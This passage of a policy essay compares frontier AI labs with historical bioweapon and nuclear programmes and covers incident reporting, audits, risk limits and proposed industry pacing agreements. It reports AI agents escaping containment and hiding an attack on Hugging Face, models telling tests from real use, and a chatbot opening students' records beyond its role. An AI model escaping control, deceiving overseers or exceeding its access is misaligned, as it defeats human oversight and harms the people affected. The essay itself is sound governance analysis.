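Yet someone can admit that a technology is very dangerous and still overestimate their own ability to handle it. Amodei argues that the world is safer with Anthropic than without it. He says its good practices pressure competitors to copy them, because job candidates tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. His argument works only if Anthropic is safer than its rivals by enough to make up for that extra speed, and the company could overestimate its safety advantage even while warning about AI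 in general.

Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. That promise is useful only if the company would notice this in time, and its main evidence would come from tests that the models can increasingly distinguish from real use. The escapes in the summer of 2026 are a more concrete reason for doubt, because the companies had apparently trusted barriers that then failed.

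It is less likely that AI leaders don't hear about problems, though the employees who call executives out of touch suggest that this happens to some extent. Anthropic's policy lets staff report breaches of its rules in several ways, including anonymously, and promises to protect them from retaliation. It also bars agreements that would stop former employees from raising safety concerns. Workers at Biopreparat had nothing comparable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls the company's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. In July 2026 Anthropic also restricted who sees its full risk assessments, because some of the information is highly sensitive. All staff with regular clearance used to receive them, but the policy now guarantees the unredacted version to only 200 employees, and the others get a lightly edited one.

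Most plausibly, the leaders knowingly accept the overall risk but have overestimated some of the safeguards meant to reduce it. The planners of Castle Bravo similarly knew that the explosion might be much larger than expected, but trusted a theory about fallout that was wrong. It is not yet possible to test whether AI leaders are also too optimistic about controlling superintelligence. A forecast such as Amodei's "very small" will be hard to test even later, because it includes no threshold for how many failures would prove it wrong.

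### Are the warnings exaggerated?

Some sceptics think that AI companies exaggerate the danger because it makes their products seem all-powerful. In June 2026 the Chinese technology site TMTPost accused Anthropic of crying wolf in an article titled *Anthropic “狼来了”*. The article points out that within ten days the company filed to go public, called for a halt and launched a new product, and its headline describes Anthropic as running the fastest while calling for everyone to stop.

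Companies can also gain from the regulations they ask for. Mowshowitz criticises a leaked bill that Anthropic drafted, partly because it would have overridden a lot of state law. The prospectus is weak evidence of sincerity too, because companies protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits by listing every serious risk they can think of.

If the sceptics are right, the leaders have more control than they admit, which is the opposite of overestimating it. But several facts fit badly with this view. Coxon gave up his shares and insisted that his warning was no "marketing stunt". AI stocks fell when the chief executives called for a slowdown, and Altman said that OpenAI would delay its share sale. The Hugging Face hack was an actual event, not a forecast. The dates TMTPost lists are a fair reason to judge companies by what they delay rather than by what they say. Companies may well benefit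 from some of their warnings, but self-interest does not explain the ones that cost people money.

### Chinese developers

American companies and officials often cite competition with China as a reason not to slow down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If so, some American developers may be taking risks to beat a rival that has a different goal. But Chinese companies do compete hard to build better models, and a government's plans can change before outsiders notice.

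Chinese developers used to publish very little about safety. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, a Bloomberg column about China's AI industry, Thorbecke (2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026. Developers published a safety report with only 3.6 per cent of them, or about 31.

Several companies have recently taken more precautions. Tencent issued an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included outside tests for the most serious risks, the first by a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek had outside assessors examine whether people could lose control of its V4 Pro system. Moonshot made one of its models less capable of hacking, and Alibaba has kept its most powerful version closed. Zhipu reviewed the security of its GLM 5.3 model, then published in stages the weights, which are the numbers that make the model work. Anyone can copy published weights, so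 a developer that finds a problem afterwards cannot recall them.

Thorbecke writes that Chinese officials publicly dismiss talk of human extinction as American fearmongering, but that in September the government added loss of control to its AI risk framework. She thinks the Communist Party has its own reason to be careful, because it would not want autonomous machines to threaten its rule. A safety laboratory in Shanghai tested five leading models with published weights and found early signs of abilities that could lead to a loss of human control.

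None of this shows what the heads of Chinese companies privately believe about their control. Thorbecke's account includes no Chinese counterpart to Coxon or to the employees who spoke to Axios, and people in China may have more to lose by speaking out. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, has said that self-improving AI will require international cooperation to guarantee safety "for all the world". Leaders of the American companies have said much the same, but each side still has few ways to check whether the other would slow down.

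## Which lessons from weapons programmes apply to AI

AI companies work much more openly than the weapons programmes did. They sell their models to the public, publish test results, and face scrutiny from journalists and courts. The Soviet government denied the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak for thirteen years, but the public learned about the attack on Hugging Face the same summer it happened.

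This openness mostly covers finished products. August (2026) writes in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* that OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs for weeks before anyone outside the company learned of that escape. By late September, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Much of the danger comes from unreleased models, which companies have commercial reasons to keep secret.

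### How AI differs from a microbe

Some of the old methods of containment do not work for AI. The weapons programmes put dangerous tests on islands and drew exclusion zones around them, but distance does not contain an AI agent that can reach the internet. Microbes need suitable conditions and time to spread, while a copied model can reach another continent within hours. Stealing a model leaves the original in place, so its owner may not notice the theft. Britain was able to decontaminate Gruinard, but a company cannot delete copies it cannot find. Unlike a microbe, a model may also behave differently when it identifies a situation as a test.

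Other differences make AI easier to study. The designers of Castle Bravo had only one earlier full-scale American test to learn from, while an AI company can repeat an experiment thousands of times and record every step.

Writers on AI policy disagree about the comparison with weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that AI most resembles nuclear, chemical and biological technology, because it could be central to a country's power and could also cause mass destruction. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) replies that AI is not itself a weapon, and that its military value is much harder to demonstrate than a bomb's. This disagreement matters more for military planning than for safety, because developers can lose control of a technology even if it is not a good weapon.

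### Reporting incidents without blame

At Camp Detrick, Wedum's safety staff learned to protect workers who reported their own mistakes. Many organisations that use AI do not yet record theirs. August, who audits AI systems, describes a university chatbot that was supposed to answer general questions but began opening students' personal records. The engineers fixed the fault but did not officially record it, because no rule required them to. Most of the organisations August audits keep no records of such near misses.

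Recent laws require the largest developers to report some incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, gives them 15 days to tell the state about a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Most of the incidents it lists involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The concealed attack on Hugging Face may have met that definition, but the university's near miss would not.

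The California law also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer, including some that advanced the state of the art, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on an article by Anthropic's Jared Kaplan. An accident with one of those models might therefore fall outside the law.

The European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025. Similar duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, begin in December 2027. August points out that a near miss that harmed nobody would not count as a serious incident.

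California and the EU both protect some whistleblowers. California's 2025 law bars retaliation against employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks, and requires large developers to offer an anonymous reporting channel. An engineer outside the safety team who noticed a problem would have to rely on older, more general laws. The EU's whistleblower directive protects a wider range of workers who report breaches of the AI Act.

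These laws punish silence and retaliation, but employees and companies still have other reasons to keep quiet. Employees who own shares may lose money if bad news gets out, and a company that reports every near miss may look more dangerous than a competitor that reports none. California reduces this risk to a company's reputation by keeping individual reports confidential. But other developers can learn from an accident only if the state publishes enough detail, and companies will worry that the same detail could help their rivals.

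### Outside inspection

After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors had much stronger powers in Iraq than any AI evaluator has today. The Security Council had ordered Iraq to disarm and kept economic sanctions in place until it complied. Iraq still hid its offensive biological programme from them for four years. The inspectors made progress partly by checking Iraq's statements against foreign suppliers' records, which showed that it had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use.

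The inspections in Iraq were more effective than they seemed at the time. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles of biological weapons. American officials had trusted the defector Curveball, although inspectors who had returned a few months before the war had found no evidence of a revived programme.

AI evaluators depend much more on the goodwill of the companies they examine. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic gave METR access to confidential evidence but kept the right to remove non-public information from the published report. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other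 AI developers".

Rivalry therefore directly reduced what the public could check. METR had negotiated the right to say when its findings depended on missing evidence, so readers at least know about the gap. The gap still matters because METR thought much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and other experts cannot now offer their own interpretations.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them about as much access as its own risk assessors have. The evaluators would verify safety practices and report incidents. This would be a clear improvement on the visits to Dugway, where inspectors did not examine how staff made the samples. But a company can stop inviting inspectors, and it is most likely to do so when it is falling behind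 or has something to hide.

August proposes making independent audits compulsory and extending them to the environments where companies test unreleased models. A government inspector bound to secrecy could see evidence that a company would not show its competitors. The public would then have to trust the inspector, but that is easier than trusting each company to judge itself.

### Numerical risk limits

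Nuclear engineers can compare a reactor's estimated risk with an agreed limit. Khlaaf and Myers West trace this method to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later on commercial nuclear power. Starr thought scientists should estimate risks, but the public and its representatives should decide how much risk to tolerate. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of one death a year for every 10,000 people, about the risk people accept in everyday life.

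Engineers can turn such a limit into requirements for particular equipment. At the strictest of four standard levels, for example, a safety system may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. The developer then writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system meets the requirement in its intended setting.

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies still use this method's terms but have abandoned its rigour. The companies' frameworks refer to "large-scale catastrophe" without defining it or giving a maximum probability. Google DeepMind proposed using a safety case to help set a target, although a safety case is supposed to show that a system meets an existing target. The people who build the technology also decide how much danger everyone else should bear. Khlaaf and Myers West blame this largely on talk of an arms race with China, which makes weaker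 standards seem necessary for national security.

They are right that companies' promises are hard to check without numbers, as with Amodei's "very small" risk. But they focus mainly on the military use of AI and treat the danger of models acting on their own as speculative. They wrote before the escapes of 2026, which make that position harder to defend.

The nuclear record is also less encouraging about numerical safety limits than the history cited for them suggests. Starr's limit was for power stations, which a country can usually wait another year to build. A limit also protects only the people it covers, and only if somebody can enforce it. The Castle Bravo task force had a radiation limit for its own staff, but that did not protect the people of Ailuk.

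A limit for AI would also need to cover disasters that kill many people at once. A technology with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone on Earth would just meet Starr's limit on each person's risk, but over a century the chance of extinction would be about 1 per cent. Safety engineers therefore distinguish the risk to an individual from "societal risk", the chance of a single accident that kills many people.

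Showing that a system meets a strict limit on risk takes a lot of evidence. To be 95 per cent confident that something fails less than once in 10,000 uses, a tester needs about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. An AI company could run that many, but they would prove little if the model detected that it was being tested or if real use differed from the trials. Nobody can run repeated trials of a global catastrophe, so any estimate of that risk would rest mostly on argument. A company under competitive pressure can raise a limit it set itself, or choose more optimistic assumptions if the limit is fixed. People who do not profit from the launch should therefore set the limit and estimate the risk.

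### Agreed restraint

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union broke it on a huge scale. The proposals that AI leaders made in late 2026 also lack a way to check compliance.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models better. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI also published its own scores for the first time. These fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for its newest models (lower is better). In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expected further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70.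 He did not know what those abilities would be, and he expected models to become better at recognising tests.

Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, turned the idea into two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed evolving limits on how far superintelligence exceeds people, and said developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026) concludes in a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, that the proposal amounts to no limits at all. That is a little harsh, because OpenAI had published information that helps its competitors,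 but the proposal restrains nobody until somebody sets a specific numerical limit.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's own scores and offered to work on shared measures. But he had three objections to relying on perplexity, and 凤凰网科技 summarises them.

Perplexity measures only what a model learns from reading text. It misses what the model learns from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward it for doing tasks well. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better perplexity score than its o3 model, but on Anthropic's overall measure of ability, GPT-4.5 scored 137 points and o3 scored 149. A limit on perplexity could therefore have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) adds that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had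 similar perplexity scores although they came out almost three years apart.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could change its training to worsen the score without making the model less capable. The third is that a limit on the first stage would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

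Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. He thinks these measures could support Amodei's proposal that companies wait for a period after training a model before using it to build a stronger one.

Even perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies. Models divide text into small units called tokens, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word. A simple comparison would make Anthropic look closer to a limit than it is, so the company has a stake in which measure is used. This stake does not weaken Kaplan's first objection, because his examples are OpenAI's models.

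Companies could evade other kinds of limit too. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, consider restricting the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. They want a definition that would still work if companies relabelled their research. The safest definition would count everything a company does, but would discourage safety research, so they propose exempting some work. Each exemption gives a company that is falling behind another way to hide capabilities research.

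Governments have also begun to propose agreements. The Next Web reported that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". His office says it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

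The British proposal could do more than the other to restrain competition, because the G20 includes both the United States and China. But it is only a proposal, and a broad agreement is easiest to reach when it requires little of its members. An AI agreement would need checks strong enough to convince each side that its rivals were also holding back.

### Would slowing down help a less careful rival?

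Many AI leaders argue that if careful developers slow down, less careful ones will take the lead. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, which offers some support for this argument. But the United States could still rely on its nuclear weapons, while an AI company that stopped might have nothing comparable to rely on.

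The argument for racing assumes that the rival would continue regardless and is less careful. American scientists wrongly assumed that Germany would keep pursuing an atomic bomb, and an AI developer that overrates its own safety may be wrong to think its rival is less careful.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think developers have no reliable way to control a superintelligence, so it would probably cause a catastrophe whoever built it. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. In their own judgement, the risk of losing control is high if the American government races for global dominance and low if countries agree to halt, but they admit that a halt would be difficult to carry out. They therefore want governments first to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop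 dangerous development if they later decide to. Even people who think a halt is unnecessary today could support that.

Hendrycks and colleagues agree that every country would be in danger if a hurried project lost control of its AI, but they do not think voluntary pauses can end the race. They expect governments to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that seeks dominance. If they are right, leading the race is less safe than it looks, because the leader would become a target for sabotage. But Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under such threats as high, and think the arrangement would be stable only if countries could see one another's projects. These threats would also give developers a new reason for secrecy, which did much damage in the Soviet programme.

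August accepts that no company or country can risk stopping first, but argues that this is no reason to reject oversight. Without requiring a pause, governments could make developers register frontier models before release, report incidents by a legal deadline and admit independent auditors. Companies would lose some time and secrecy, but the burden would probably be much smaller than that of a pause.

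Short pauses may also set a company back less than the argument implies. OpenAI says it stopped training and testing its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped. By late November it had an unreleased model with a better perplexity score than any model it had released. This example is weak evidence about a pause of a year or more, which would give rivals much more time to catch up.

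According to Stanciuc, Altman has said that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. But the clause about competitors that OpenAI added to its framework in 2025 allows OpenAI to do this.
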